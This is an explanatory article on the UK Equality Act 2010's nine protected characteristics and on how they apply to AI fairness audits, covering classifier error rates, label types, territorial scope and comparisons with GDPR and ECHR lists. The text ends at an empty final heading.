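# Protected characteristics in the UK Equality Act 2010 and their use in AI fairness audits

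## The Equality Act 2010 and what a fairness audit measures

The *Equality Act 2010* is the main anti-discrimination statute in England, Wales and Scotland; Northern Ireland has separate equality law. It received Royal Assent on 8 April 2010, and most of its central provisions took effect that October. It replaced older statutes that mostly covered one ground of discrimination each, including the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, the Race Relations Act 1976 and the Disability Discrimination Act 1995.

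The Act covers most settings in which organisations make decisions about people: employment, education, housing, services to the public, public functions such as policing and tax collection, and associations that select their members and have at least 25 of them. Protection depends on the nine protected characteristics listed in section 4: age, sex, race, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Part 3 of the Act, on services and public functions, leaves out marriage and civil partnership and does not protect people under 18 from age discrimination.

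Employers, banks, councils and social media companies now use automated systems to sort people and what they write. A fairness audit tests whether such a system's errors or outcomes differ between groups of people. The auditor has to choose the groups, and in Britain the Act's nine protected characteristics are an obvious source. The Act has also shaped how people frame the problem. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for civil servants, uses harassment, direct discrimination and indirect discrimination as the basis for three questions that a team should ask about any AI project. But the Act is about how an organisation treats a person, while many audits, especially those of content moderation, label pieces of text. What these audits show about discrimination under the Act depends on how far a label on a text can stand in for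 the treatment of a person.

### The Services Code

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the equality regulator for England, Scotland and Wales. Its fullest account of the Act outside employment and education is the *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026), or the Services Code. The title keeps the word "draft" from the version that went before Parliament on 21 May 2026. Neither House voted against it in the 40 days allowed, according to the Scottish Government's notice on the approval process, *Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026). The Services Code came into force on 5 August 2026 (Carey, 2026, *Revised Code of Practice issued by Equality and Human Rights Commission*) and replaced a code from 2011.

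The Services Code is guidance and imposes no legal obligations of its own. Only courts and tribunals can state with authority what the Act means, but they must consider any part of the Code that appears relevant, and a provider that has followed it may find a claim easier to defend. An audit report that relies on the Code should therefore cite it as the regulator's reading of the Act. It is uncertain how strongly the regulator, the EHRC, will enforce that reading. Carey quotes its previous chair, Baroness Falkner, as writing that a lack of funding would leave the law unenforced by the EHRC. Individuals can still sue in the county court or, in Scotland, the sheriff court.

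### Direct discrimination

Under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if its credit model takes points off every applicant with Nigerian nationality.

The characteristic need not be the only reason for the treatment; a significant influence is enough. The EHRC adds that motive is irrelevant and that the influence may be unconscious, so it is no defence that a developer never meant nationality to matter. Leslie and colleagues illustrate direct discrimination with an employer who intentionally turns away a well-qualified applicant, and a reader could easily conclude from this that intention is part of the test.

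"Less favourably" implies a comparison. The court compares the claimant's treatment with that of a comparator, a person whose circumstances are not materially different from the claimant's. Often no such person exists and the court has to imagine one. This is unusually easy with an automated system, because an auditor can rerun the same application with the nationality changed and see whether the score changes. But this test can miss discrimination if the model uses a proxy, a piece of data such as a name or postcode that is associated with the characteristic, because changing the nationality field alone may not affect the score.

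An organisation generally cannot justify direct discrimination. Age is the main exception, since the Act allows less favourable treatment because of age where it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Pregnancy and maternity have a separate test in section 17, which requires only unfavourable treatment, so a claimant needs no comparator.

The characteristic also need not belong to the person who suffers. Discrimination by association occurs where, for example, an insurer's pricing model raises a woman's quote because her husband is Pakistani. Discrimination by perception occurs where the organisation gets the characteristic wrong. The EHRC gives the case of a holiday company that runs stricter checks on customers with certain Irish surnames and then refuses their bookings, on the assumption that they are Irish Travellers. Move the list of surnames into an automated fraud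 filter and the legal analysis stays the same. For an auditor this has an awkward consequence. A customer who has one of those surnames and is not a Traveller has been treated less favourably because of race, yet a dataset of self-reported ethnicity would count that customer in the unaffected group. (Neither association nor perception extends to pregnancy and maternity.)

### Indirect discrimination

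Under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone, and this puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage compared with people who do not share it. It is not indirect discrimination if the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Section 19 does not cover pregnancy and maternity, although the same facts may support a claim based on sex.

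The Services Code gives an example that could arise in a fairness audit. A council's algorithm finds more housing benefit fraud in one postcode area, so the council adds checks to every application from that area, which delays them. Many residents there are of Bangladeshi heritage, and they may have a claim unless the council can justify the policy, even though ethnicity was never entered as data. A White woman from an Irish background who lives in the same area and faces the same delay may also have a claim. Hers would rest on section 19A, in force since 1 January 2024, which extends protection to people who lack the characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage.

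Indirect discrimination is the part of the law that most resembles an audit, because it involves comparing proportions. The EHRC gives the example of a council that offers a hall for residents' meetings only on Friday evenings. The ward has 5,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are Jewish. At least 500 of the Jewish residents, or half, cannot attend because of the Sabbath, compared with very few of the other 4,000, so the council must justify the practice or change it. The comparison covers a pool of people, normally everyone the rule affects for better or worse, and the choice of pool can determine the result. The Services Code sets no numerical threshold for the gap. Whether a gap is large enough depends on context, including the size of the pool and the actual numbers behind the percentages. Where the numbers are small, a court may turn to an expert instead.

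The council in the postcode example could still try to justify its checks by showing that they serve the legitimate aim of preventing fraud, that nothing less intrusive would do, and that the benefit outweighs the harm. It would need evidence, because generalisations would not be enough. A fairness audit can measure the gap between groups and may show that a different threshold would shrink it, but it cannot determine whether the aim justifies the harm.

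Auditors often look at combinations of characteristics, for instance whether a system fails more often for Black women than for Black men or White women. Section 14 of the Act would let a claimant rely on a combination of two characteristics in a direct discrimination claim, but no government has brought it into force. A gap that appears only for a combination may be a serious fault in a system and still fit poorly with the claims now available.

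### Harassment and the public sector equality duty

Harassment, under section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010*, is unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that has the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. In judging the effect, a court considers the person's own perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. Leslie and colleagues illustrate this test with a customer support chatbot built on a language model trained on text scraped from the internet. If the chatbot answered a customer with racial slurs, the organisation running it could face a claim.

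The Act's protection from harassment by service providers is narrower than its general definition of harassment, covering only age, disability, gender reassignment, race and sex. If a service provider abuses a customer for being gay or Muslim, the customer has to claim direct discrimination instead and show that the abuse was a detriment. A harassment test that counts all nine protected characteristics is therefore wider than the law on harassment by service providers.

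Unlike all of these, the public sector equality duty applies even if nobody has suffered discrimination. Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires public authorities, when exercising their functions, to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful conduct, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. A department that introduces a model to flag suspicious benefit claims must therefore consider how the model will affect claimants with different characteristics. According to the EHRC, a body needs enough evidence about the effects of its policies to do this, and that evidence may be statistical. An audit is one way to get it. If the department later has to justify indirect discrimination in court, how it carried out the duty is likely to be relevant.

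The public sector equality duty requires decision-makers to have due regard to equality, but it does not dictate what they decide. Section 156 rules out private-law claims for breach, though the EHRC can assess compliance and issue notices. The duty does not apply to a commercial platform moderating its own users' posts.

### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a system that sorts inputs, such as posts or benefit claims, into categories. A moderation classifier flags posts as harmful or lets them through. To test one, auditors need a set of posts with the right answers attached, and these usually come from human annotators who follow a codebook, the written rules for which label to give. The classifier can then go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

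- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses.

The false positive rate is calculated from harmless posts only, and the false negative rate from harmful posts only. The invented figures below are for a classifier that has checked 1,000 posts by each of two groups of authors.

| | Posts by group A | Posts by group B |
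|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 40 | 80 |
| **False positive rate** | **5%** | **10%** |
| Harmful posts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful posts missed | 60 | 20 |
| **False negative rate** | **30%** | **10%** |
| Posts classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the same for both groups, but the errors differ. Harmless posts by authors in group B are flagged twice as often as those by authors in group A, while harmful posts by authors in group A stay up three times as often as those by authors in group B. An audit of outcomes alone would compare the share of all posts flagged, 18% for group A and 26% for group B, and could not show how much of that difference came from mistakes.

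The false positive rate is the closest of these figures to a legal comparison, because it is calculated only from harmless posts and so holds one important circumstance equal. But it counts posts, whereas the test for indirect discrimination compares proportions of people. The 80 harmless posts flagged in group B could come from 80 authors or from three. An auditor concerned with the Act would also report the share of users in each group who had at least one harmless post flagged.

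### What the labels describe

The columns of that table stand for groups of authors. Many audits of moderation have columns that stand for something else, and the difference is easy to miss, because the headings (women, Muslims, disabled people) may look identical. An audit can use three kinds of label:

- A target label records the group that a piece of content attacks.
- A mention label records the group that a piece of content names, whether or not it attacks it.
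- A person label records a characteristic of the person whom a decision affects, such as a post's author or a benefit claimant.

A post that calls gay people evil has "gay people" as both its target label and its mention label. If a gay teenager quotes the insult to complain about it, the mention label is the same but there is no target. Neither label records the author's own sexual orientation, religion or age, and usually nothing in the text reveals them.

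The type of label limits which error rates an auditor can calculate. A harmless post attacks nobody, so it has no target label. An auditor with only target labels can therefore calculate a false negative rate for each group but no false positive rate. To check whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless posts about Muslims, the auditor needs mention labels. Person labels allow the auditor to calculate both rates, and they are the only kind that makes sense for benefit claims, loans or job applications.

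The type of label also changes who an error harms. If the table's columns were target labels, a false negative rate of 30% for group A would mean that 30% of the attacks on group A stayed online, harming its members. With person labels, the same rate means that the classifier is lenient towards authors in group A.

Of the three, only the person label corresponds directly to a question under the Act. The Act regulates how employers, service providers, public bodies and others treat particular people, whereas a target label on its own describes a text. The Act does not define hate speech or list things that people may not say about a group. A service provider is not automatically liable for what one customer says to another, but the EHRC's position is that it could be liable if a protected characteristic is the reason it fails to act on a third party's conduct.

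Target labels can still matter to a claim, but indirectly. A social network that removes most racist abuse of one ethnic group but little of the abuse aimed at another might be giving users from the second group a poorer service. The Act treats a service of lower quality than the public usually gets as a failure to provide the service. But the claimant would be a user, and would have to show that this pattern of removals put users of that ethnicity, and the claimant personally, at a disadvantage. A false negative rate for each target group is evidence of the pattern.

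Two examples in the Services Code show the gap between the two kinds of label. In both, a community club runs an online forum for young people, some of them gay. In the first example, a religious member shares a petition from his church against council funding for gay youth groups and adds that gay people are evil. The club removes the post and bans him for a month, and he claims discrimination because of religion. The EHRC thinks he would probably lose. It draws on *Higgs v Farmor's School*, a Court of Appeal judgment about employment, which allows an employer to respond proportionately to an objectionable way of expressing a protected belief. In the second example, the member shares the same petition with a milder message, that the club's funding undermines traditional values, and another member reports it as homophobic. If the club removes the post and bans him because it assumes that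 people with his beliefs dislike gay people, it has probably discriminated against him.

An audit with target labels might file the first post under sexual orientation and mark the second as harmless. In both versions, however, the claimant is the author and the protected characteristic he relies on is religion, which the target labels don't record.

### Moderation as a service, and where the Act applies

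A moderation system can fall under the Act only as part of a service. Section 29 covers anyone concerned with providing a service to the public or a section of it, whether or not for payment. They must not discriminate in the terms of the service, by ending it, or by subjecting a user to any other detriment. A classifier that closes accounts ends the service for their holders, and one that deletes or hides posts may subject users to a detriment or lower the quality of their service. Section 29 also bans discrimination in public functions, which covers automated decisions that public bodies make outside any service, such as enforcement action.

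The Act's territorial scope is more complicated for online companies. According to the EHRC, the Act ordinarily applies to conduct in Great Britain, and British statutes are presumed not to apply abroad unless their wording clearly extends them. Schedule 25 sets special rules for information society services, which are services provided at a distance, electronically, at the user's individual request and normally for payment. The EHRC's examples include email and online newspapers. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) explain that the schedule was included to keep the Act consistent with the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000.

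Whether the Act applies then depends on where the provider is established. If that is Great Britain, the Act applies to the service, including what the provider does in the European Economic Area (the EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If it is one of those countries, the Act does not apply to anything the provider does in supplying the service, even in Great Britain. A social network established in Dublin could wrongly delete British Muslims' posts at twice the rate of everyone else's, and the Act would give them no claim over the service. The EHRC warns that these rules may change now that the United Kingdom has left the EU.

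Schedule 25 has no special rule for a provider established elsewhere, such as in California, so the ordinary rule applies. That rule fits automated moderation badly because the model may run on servers in one country, the staff who set its threshold may work in a second, and the user who loses an account may live in Leeds. Under the schedule, the location of equipment does not by itself create an establishment. The courts must decide where the discriminatory conduct takes place.

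Under Schedule 25, even a British provider does not contravene the Act merely by storing what users post, so long as it did not know that the material broke the Act, or removed it promptly once it knew. On its wording, this hosting exception covers only storage. It would help a forum that unknowingly carried a user's unlawful advertisement, such as a notice refusing lodgers of a certain race. It would be of little use to a company accused of deleting one racial group's posts more readily than another's, because deletion is the company's own act.

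## How the Act defines its nine characteristics, and how common lists differ

The *Equality Act 2010* defines eight of its nine protected characteristics in sections 5 to 12, and deals with pregnancy and maternity in sections 17 and 18. Courts apply these definitions to one claimant at a time, using medical records and witnesses. Annotators often have only a short post by a stranger, so only some of the definitions work for them.

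Auditors must closely follow the case law on sex, race and gender reassignment. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, and gender reassignment covers people at any stage of a process of reassigning their sex. The Services Code is the most recent official guide to five of the other six characteristics, but it leaves out marriage and civil partnership. According to DWF's *EHRC Code of Practice for service providers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the final Code is the same as the draft laid before Parliament in May.

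### Age

Section 5 defines age by age group, which can be a single age or a range of ages. Everyone therefore belongs to several groups at once. The EHRC gives the example of a woman of 25, who shares the characteristic with other 25-year-olds, with the under-30s and with young adults. According to the Explanatory Notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, a 21-year-old does not share the characteristic with "people in their forties", but they all belong to the under-fifties. The Act does not fix the group for comparison. A man of 86 might compare himself with the under-80s or with everyone who is not a pensioner, depending on the circumstances.

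The law leaves the choice of age bands open, and an auditor who fixes them in advance can change the result. In an invented example, a fraud model checks 1,000 honest claims from each of four age bands. It wrongly flags 40 claims in each of the bands 18 to 34, 35 to 49 and 50 to 64, and 100 claims from people aged 65 or over. If the auditor draws the line at 65, older claimants have a false positive rate of 10%, against 4% for everyone else. If the line is at 50, the rates are 7% and 4%. A claimant of 70 would want the first comparison. An auditor who has dates of birth can run both, but one who knows only whether each claimant is over 50 cannot.

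A person label for age is therefore easy to apply if the data keeps the exact age. Text is harder to label because words such as "grandad" or "grey-haired" can identify an age group without giving a number, and the EHRC points out that "young" means different ages for an athlete and a pensioner. An annotator can usually tell that a post is about old or young people, but not which ages the author would include.

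### Disability

Section 6 defines a disability as a physical or mental impairment whose adverse effect on how a person carries out normal day-to-day activities is both "substantial" and "long-term".

Impairment is a broad idea. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, list conditions that courts and tribunals have accepted as disabilities, including dyslexia, depression, a peanut allergy and a severe case of eczema. "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial, a much lower bar than the everyday word suggests. The court looks at what the person cannot do, or can do only with difficulty, and does not weigh this against what they can do. It also ignores the benefit of treatment. A man whose medication and counselling keep his depression under control still has a disability if it would otherwise return. (Glasses and contact lenses are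 an exception, so ordinary short sight does not count.)

An impairment is "long-term" if it has lasted at least 12 months, or is likely to last that long or for the rest of the person's life. The court judges this from the facts at the date of the alleged discrimination.

The EHRC gives the example of a woman with menopausal symptoms who sleeps badly, reads and writes more slowly than before, and forgets things such as her car's registration number. Reading and remembering are normal day-to-day activities, and the effect on them is more than trivial. She may well have a disability if the symptoms have lasted a year or are likely to, but not if they began in March and her doctor expects them to be gone by August. The Explanatory Notes describe a warehouse worker with a heart condition who can no longer lift heavy stock. That alone would not be enough, because lifting heavy stock is not a normal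 day-to-day activity, but he also struggles to lift a chair, and that does count.

Some conditions bypass all or part of this test. Cancer, HIV infection and multiple sclerosis count as disabilities from diagnosis, and a sight impairment counts once a consultant ophthalmologist has certified it. The law treats a severe disfigurement as having a substantial effect even if it does not. A condition that comes and goes, such as chronic fatigue syndrome or colitis, can still count as a disability on good days, and a past disability usually counts too.

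Regulations exclude other conditions altogether:

- addiction to alcohol, nicotine or any other substance, unless it began with medical treatment
- hay fever, unless it aggravates another condition
- a tendency to set fires, to steal, or to abuse other people physically or sexually
- exhibitionism and voyeurism

An annotator could learn the list of exclusions in a few minutes, but there is no complete list of the conditions that count as disabilities. A post that mocks wheelchair users plainly concerns disability. One that mocks people with bad backs may or may not, because only some bad backs meet the test. One that calls alcoholics worthless attacks people for a condition that the law excludes, although many annotators would file it under disability or health. When the label describes a person rather than a post, it usually comes from a question on a form. Someone with well-controlled epilepsy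 may answer that they are not disabled and still have the protected characteristic.

### Reasonable adjustments and group statistics

Disability would pose a further problem even if it were labelled perfectly. Binns and Kirkham argue that AI fairness needs a different approach for disability than for other characteristics, largely because the law does more than forbid unequal treatment. It also requires organisations to make reasonable adjustments. If a rule, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled, the organisation must take reasonable steps to remove the disadvantage. What is reasonable depends on the person's circumstances, and a step can be reasonable even if it offers only a prospect of working.

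Most fairness methods compare averages between groups, which assumes that people fall neatly into groups. Binns and Kirkham say this assumption is wrong for every protected characteristic but especially for disability, because impairments come in so many forms and degrees. An average can therefore hide large differences within a group. Suppose a bank's voice-recognition system fails to recognise 2% of disabled customers and 2% of all others. Of the 1,000 disabled customers, 20 have a stammer, and the system fails to recognise 18 of them but only two of the other 980. An audit would find no gap between disabled and non-disabled customers, even though nine out of ten customers who stammer could not get into their accounts.

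The Act uses narrower groups than the broad column. Under section 6, people share the characteristic only if they have the same disability, so an indirect discrimination claim by a customer who stammers would compare people who stammer with people who do not. An auditor could split the column in the same way, but in a group of 20 customers one extra failure changes the failure rate by five percentage points, and the data may include nobody with some rarer impairments.

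Disabled people can also bring a claim that needs no comparison with how others are treated. Under section 15, an organisation discriminates if it treats a disabled person unfavourably because of something arising from their disability, unless it can justify the treatment or could not reasonably have known of the disability. Binns and Kirkham describe lenders whose models associate correct capital letters in an application with creditworthiness. An applicant with dyslexia could lose marks for capitalisation errors that have nothing to do with repaying a loan. If the lender knew of the dyslexia, the applicant could challenge the decision without showing how dyslexic applicants fare in general.

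The argument has limits, some of which Binns and Kirkham acknowledge. Employers must make adjustments for particular people, but service providers and public bodies must anticipate the needs of disabled people they have not yet met. To do that, a provider needs some idea of which groups its system fails, and comparing groups is a sensible way to find out. For an employer that scores video interviews automatically, Binns and Kirkham suggest comparing the scores of applicants with and without speech impairments. They accept that fairness methods may help disabled people where there is enough data and adequate privacy protection. Their case is strongest against treating a group result as conclusive. An employer whose audit found no overall gap would still owe an adjustment to an applicant whose stammer the software could not handle.

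### Marriage and civil partnership

Section 8 covers only people who are married or in a civil partnership. A married man and a woman in a civil partnership share the characteristic. According to the Explanatory Notes, people who are engaged or divorced do not have it. Because marriages are publicly recorded, an organisation could determine with near certainty whether a person meets the definition.

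The label is also easy to apply to text, as long as annotators keep to the narrow meaning. A post that sneers at wives or husbands mentions married people, but one that sneers at single mothers or unmarried couples who live together does not, although it is about relationships. At work the protection is narrower still, because section 13 requires the claimant to be the one who is married or in a civil partnership, which rules out claims by association.

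### Pregnancy and maternity

For services, section 17 protects a woman from being treated unfavourably because she is pregnant, has given birth within the past 26 weeks, or is breastfeeding during those weeks. If her baby is stillborn, the protection applies if the pregnancy had lasted more than 24 weeks. A café that turns away a woman for breastfeeding a four-month-old commits pregnancy and maternity discrimination. If the baby is eight months old, the 26 weeks have passed and she has to claim sex discrimination instead, normally by comparing her treatment with a man's. The EHRC interprets the provisions as applying on the basis of sex at birth, so that trans men have the same protection.

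Section 18 sets a different period for work. It starts when the pregnancy begins and ends with the woman's maternity leave, or earlier if she returns to work. If she has no right to such leave, it ends two weeks after the pregnancy does. Since 1 January 2024 the section has also covered unfavourable treatment after that period because of the pregnancy or an illness it caused during the period.

A person label for this characteristic therefore goes out of date. A benefits office that recorded a claimant as pregnant last January cannot reuse the record in December without knowing when she gave birth. In text, annotators are likely to apply the label too broadly. "Pregnant women" is clear enough, but a post about "mothers" mostly describes people who gave birth years ago and do not have the characteristic.

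When software guesses from shopping or browsing that a woman is pregnant, the legal basis for a discrimination claim depends on whether the guess is correct. The EHRC describes a salsa club that takes a woman off its mailing list on learning that she is pregnant, because it assumes that she will not want to dance. This is likely to be unlawful, and would be equally so if software removed her. But discrimination by perception does not extend to pregnancy, so a woman removed because of a wrong guess would need another basis for a claim, most probably sex.

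### Religion or belief

Section 10 protects any religion, any religious or philosophical belief, and the lack of either. A religion need not be large or well known, but it must have a clear structure and belief system. Rastafarianism and the Baha'i faith qualify, and a denomination can too. Depending on the context, Methodists may share the characteristic with one another as Methodists, or with Catholics as Christians. Protection also covers ways of manifesting a belief, such as wearing certain clothes or expressing religious views online, if they are closely and directly enough connected with it.

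Philosophical belief has a more elaborate test, which comes from *Grainger v Nicholson*, a judgment of the Employment Appeal Tribunal in 2009. Tim Nicholson alleged that his employer had made him redundant because of his belief in man-made climate change, and the tribunal accepted that such a belief could qualify. The Explanatory Notes and the Services Code both repeat its five criteria:

1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
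2. It is a belief, and not an opinion that rests on the information available at the time.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It reaches a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It deserves respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

Humanism, atheism and ethical veganism meet all five criteria. Supporting a football team does not, however sincere the supporter, probably because it fails the third and fourth. A resident's view that the council should scrap a bus lane because recent traffic counts show delays probably fails the second, since new counts might change her mind.

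The fifth criterion sets a low threshold, so it excludes fewer offensive views than its wording suggests. According to the EHRC, a belief fails only if it involves a very grave violation of other people's rights, "tantamount to the destruction of those rights". The Services Code gives the example of a man who believes in the superiority of one racial group and makes the important decisions in his life accordingly. Even if he is sincere and his belief is coherent, it is not protected because it is incompatible with human dignity. Many beliefs that a moderator would find objectionable are protected, including the belief that same-sex relationships are sinful.

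An annotator cannot apply these criteria to a post, because they include whether the person sincerely holds the belief, which a court decides by hearing evidence. Two people may call themselves vegan, one because she thinks it wrong to exploit animals and the other because of his cholesterol, and only the first has a philosophical belief. Annotators can recognise named religions and a short list of beliefs that courts have already accepted. This rule is workable for text, but it excludes beliefs that courts have not yet considered. Forms that ask people to choose a religion also miss some beliefs, because an ethical vegan who ticks "no religion" has not recorded her belief about animals.

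### Sexual orientation

Section 12 recognises orientation towards people of the same sex, people of the opposite sex, or people of either sex. A gay man and a lesbian therefore have the same sexual orientation under the Act, even though audits often give them separate columns. The definition covers feelings as well as conduct, and the Explanatory Notes give the example of a man who is attracted to both men and women but has had relationships only with women. As worded, the section leaves out asexual people, because a person who is attracted to nobody fits none of the three descriptions.

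It also leaves out trans people as such. The EHRC describes gender reassignment as a separate characteristic, unrelated to sexual orientation, although people often group the two under "LGBTQ+". A single LGBTQ+ column mixes at least two protected characteristics with some identities that fall under neither. A system that handled posts about gay people well and posts about trans people badly could look average in that column. Annotators can usually tell whether a text concerns sexual orientation or gender reassignment, but labels for people have to come from the people themselves.

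Treating people differently by marital status can lead to a claim of sexual orientation discrimination even where the marriage and civil partnership characteristic does not apply. The EHRC gives the hypothetical example of a travel agency that offers a cheap room upgrade to a woman celebrating her anniversary with her husband, but not to a woman celebrating hers with her female civil partner. The Act's protection for marriage and civil partnership does not cover services. But under section 23, the second woman can still compare herself with the first, despite their different legal statuses, and claim discrimination because of sexual orientation. A booking system that gives a discount to customers marked "married" could lead to the same claim.

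### Whom each characteristic protects

Everyone has an age, a sex, a racial group and, with the exception just noted, a sexual orientation, and the Act protects lack of religion as it does religion. For these five characteristics, people on either side of a comparison can bring a claim. A man can sue a service that favours women, and an atheist can sue one that favours churchgoers. If a classifier removed harmless posts by Christians more often than those by Muslims, the legal question would be the same as if the gap were reversed.

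The other four characteristics protect only one side. A single person who loses a job because the employer prefers married staff cannot rely on the marriage characteristic. A man cannot claim sex discrimination because a store reserves a rest area for pregnant and breastfeeding women, since under section 13 courts must disregard special treatment in connection with pregnancy, childbirth or maternity. Under an explicit rule in the Act, treating disabled people more favourably is not discrimination against people who are not disabled. Non-disabled people can claim direct disability discrimination only if the organisation thought they were disabled or treated them badly because of their association with a disabled person. The Act has no such explicit rule for gender reassignment, but protection is still one-sided because the definition covers trans people and gives everyone else no equivalent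 characteristic.

Fairness metrics normally don't capture this distinction, because a gap of five points is the same size whichever group it favours. If an audit finds that a recruitment tool gives disabled applicants higher scores than others with similar qualifications, equality law allows that difference and may sometimes require it. Binns and Kirkham suggest that the employer with the video-interview software might reweight or discount the scores of applicants with speech impairments. Doing the same for women or for one ethnic group would risk direct discrimination against everyone else, and the Act's exceptions for positive action are narrow.

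Section 27 forbids victimisation, whatever the victim's characteristics. Victimisation means subjecting someone to a detriment because they have brought a claim under the Act, given evidence in one or alleged a breach, or because the organisation believes they have done so or may do so. A platform that closed a user's account because she had accused it of racism could be liable regardless of her race. An audit that sorts users by protected characteristic would be unlikely to detect this.

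### Where each characteristic applies

A characteristic can apply in one setting and not in another. The table shows where each one applies under the *Equality Act 2010* to discrimination, harassment and the public sector equality duty. "Services" includes public functions.

| | Discrimination at work | Discrimination in services | Harassment at work | Harassment in services | Public sector equality duty |
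|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | Yes | From age 18 | Yes | From age 18 | Yes |
| **Disability** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Gender reassignment** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Marriage and civil partnership** | Yes | No | No | No | In part |
| **Pregnancy and maternity** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Race** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Religion or belief** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
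| **Sex** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Sexual orientation** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Marriage and civil partnership has the most gaps in protection. Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires public bodies to consider equality of opportunity and good relations for the other eight characteristics, but not for this one. They must still have regard to the need to eliminate unlawful conduct, including discrimination against married employees. The lack of specific protection against harassment related to pregnancy matters less than it appears to, because abusing a woman for breastfeeding, for instance, may be harassment related to sex.

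The table simplifies the rules on age. Private clubs and other associations may not discriminate against members of any age, so a 16-year-old is protected as a member of a chess club with 25 members but not as a customer of a social network. An equal pay claim, in which an employee compares her pay with a colleague's, covers only differences between men and women. According to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026), the government plans to extend these claims to race and disability, but for now people who are paid less for either reason must claim direct or indirect discrimination.

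Which of the nine characteristics belong in an audit therefore depends on its purpose. An audit of a hiring tool is incomplete without marriage, but an audit of a council's housing service does not need to include it, because the rules on services do not forbid discrimination based on marriage.

### How other lists differ

Teams that build AI systems in Britain also come across lists of sensitive attributes drawn up for other purposes. Article 9 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) lists the types of personal data, called special category data, that get extra protection under data protection law. Loughborough University's *How do the protected characteristics of the Equality Act compare* matches this list with the nine characteristics and finds that age, sex, and marriage and civil partnership are ordinary personal data. Special category data also includes political opinions,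 trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data that identifies a person, none of which are protected characteristics.

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights, such as freedom of expression. Its list of grounds is open because it ends with "other status", which the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted to include sexual orientation, disability and age. Article 14 binds public authorities, but it can also affect private disputes. According to the EHRC, courts must interpret the Equality Act compatibly with Convention rights where they can, even in a claim between a customer and a company.

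| | Protected characteristic | Special category data | Named in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | Yes | No | No |
| **Disability** | Yes | Yes, as health data | No |
| **Gender reassignment** | Yes | Yes, as health data (Loughborough University) | No |
| **Marriage and civil partnership** | Yes | No | No |
| **Pregnancy and maternity** | Yes | Yes, as health data | No |
| **Race** | Yes | Racial or ethnic origin | Race, colour, national origin, national minority |
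| **Religion or belief** | Yes | Yes | Religion |
| **Sex** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Sexual orientation** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Political opinion** | Only if a philosophical belief | Yes | Yes |
| **Trade union membership** | No | Yes | No |
| **Genetic data** | No | Yes | No |
| **Language** | No | No | Yes |
| **Social origin, property** | No | No | Yes |

Lists that share a heading may not cover the same people. Race includes nationality under the Act, but a record that someone holds a French passport does not necessarily reveal their racial or ethnic origin. Loughborough University classes gender reassignment as health data, which fits a person who has had medical treatment. The Act requires no treatment, so the classification less obviously fits someone who has changed only their name, pronouns and dress.

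A team that uses the special category list to decide what to test will probably omit sex and age. These are two of the easiest characteristics to test, because the team can hold data on them without meeting the extra conditions. Political opinion is not one of the Act's characteristics, so a team that starts from the Act will leave it out, although people often accuse moderation systems of political bias.

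Summaries of the Act can also misname its characteristics. *I think this is fair* (2025), a paper on how people assess the fairness of AI, gives age, gender and race as examples of what the Act protects. The Act's term is sex, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 means biological sex. Many datasets have a self-reported "gender" column, and the answers may describe gender identity. They will match sex for most people, but the mismatches mainly affect trans and non-binary people, who are few enough that an average can hide them.

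Caring for someone is not a protected characteristic either, though it is easily mistaken for one. A woman who loses a service because she looks after her disabled son can claim disability discrimination by association, but one who looks after healthy toddlers cannot. There may be good reasons to include carers in lists of vulnerable groups, but a false positive rate for carers is not direct evidence of how a system treats people with a characteristic the Act protects.

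### What the Act leaves out

Social class is the largest omission from the nine characteristics. Section 1 of the Act does require certain public authorities making strategic decisions to consider how to reduce inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. That duty has been in force in Scotland since April 2018 and in Wales since March 2021, but not in England, and nobody can sue for a breach of it. A benefits model that treats poorer applicants worse is therefore not discriminatory under the Act for that reason alone. It may still discriminate indirectly if poverty is correlated with a characteristic such as race or disability, but an auditor would have to show that connection separately.

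Gender identity is not a characteristic either. Non-binary people are protected if they meet the definition of gender reassignment, or if someone treats them badly in the belief that they do. Genetic data is also not a characteristic. A woman with a gene variant that raises her risk of breast cancer probably has no disability under the Act, because she has no impairment yet. If she develops the disease, she is protected from the day of diagnosis.

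### Combined discrimination

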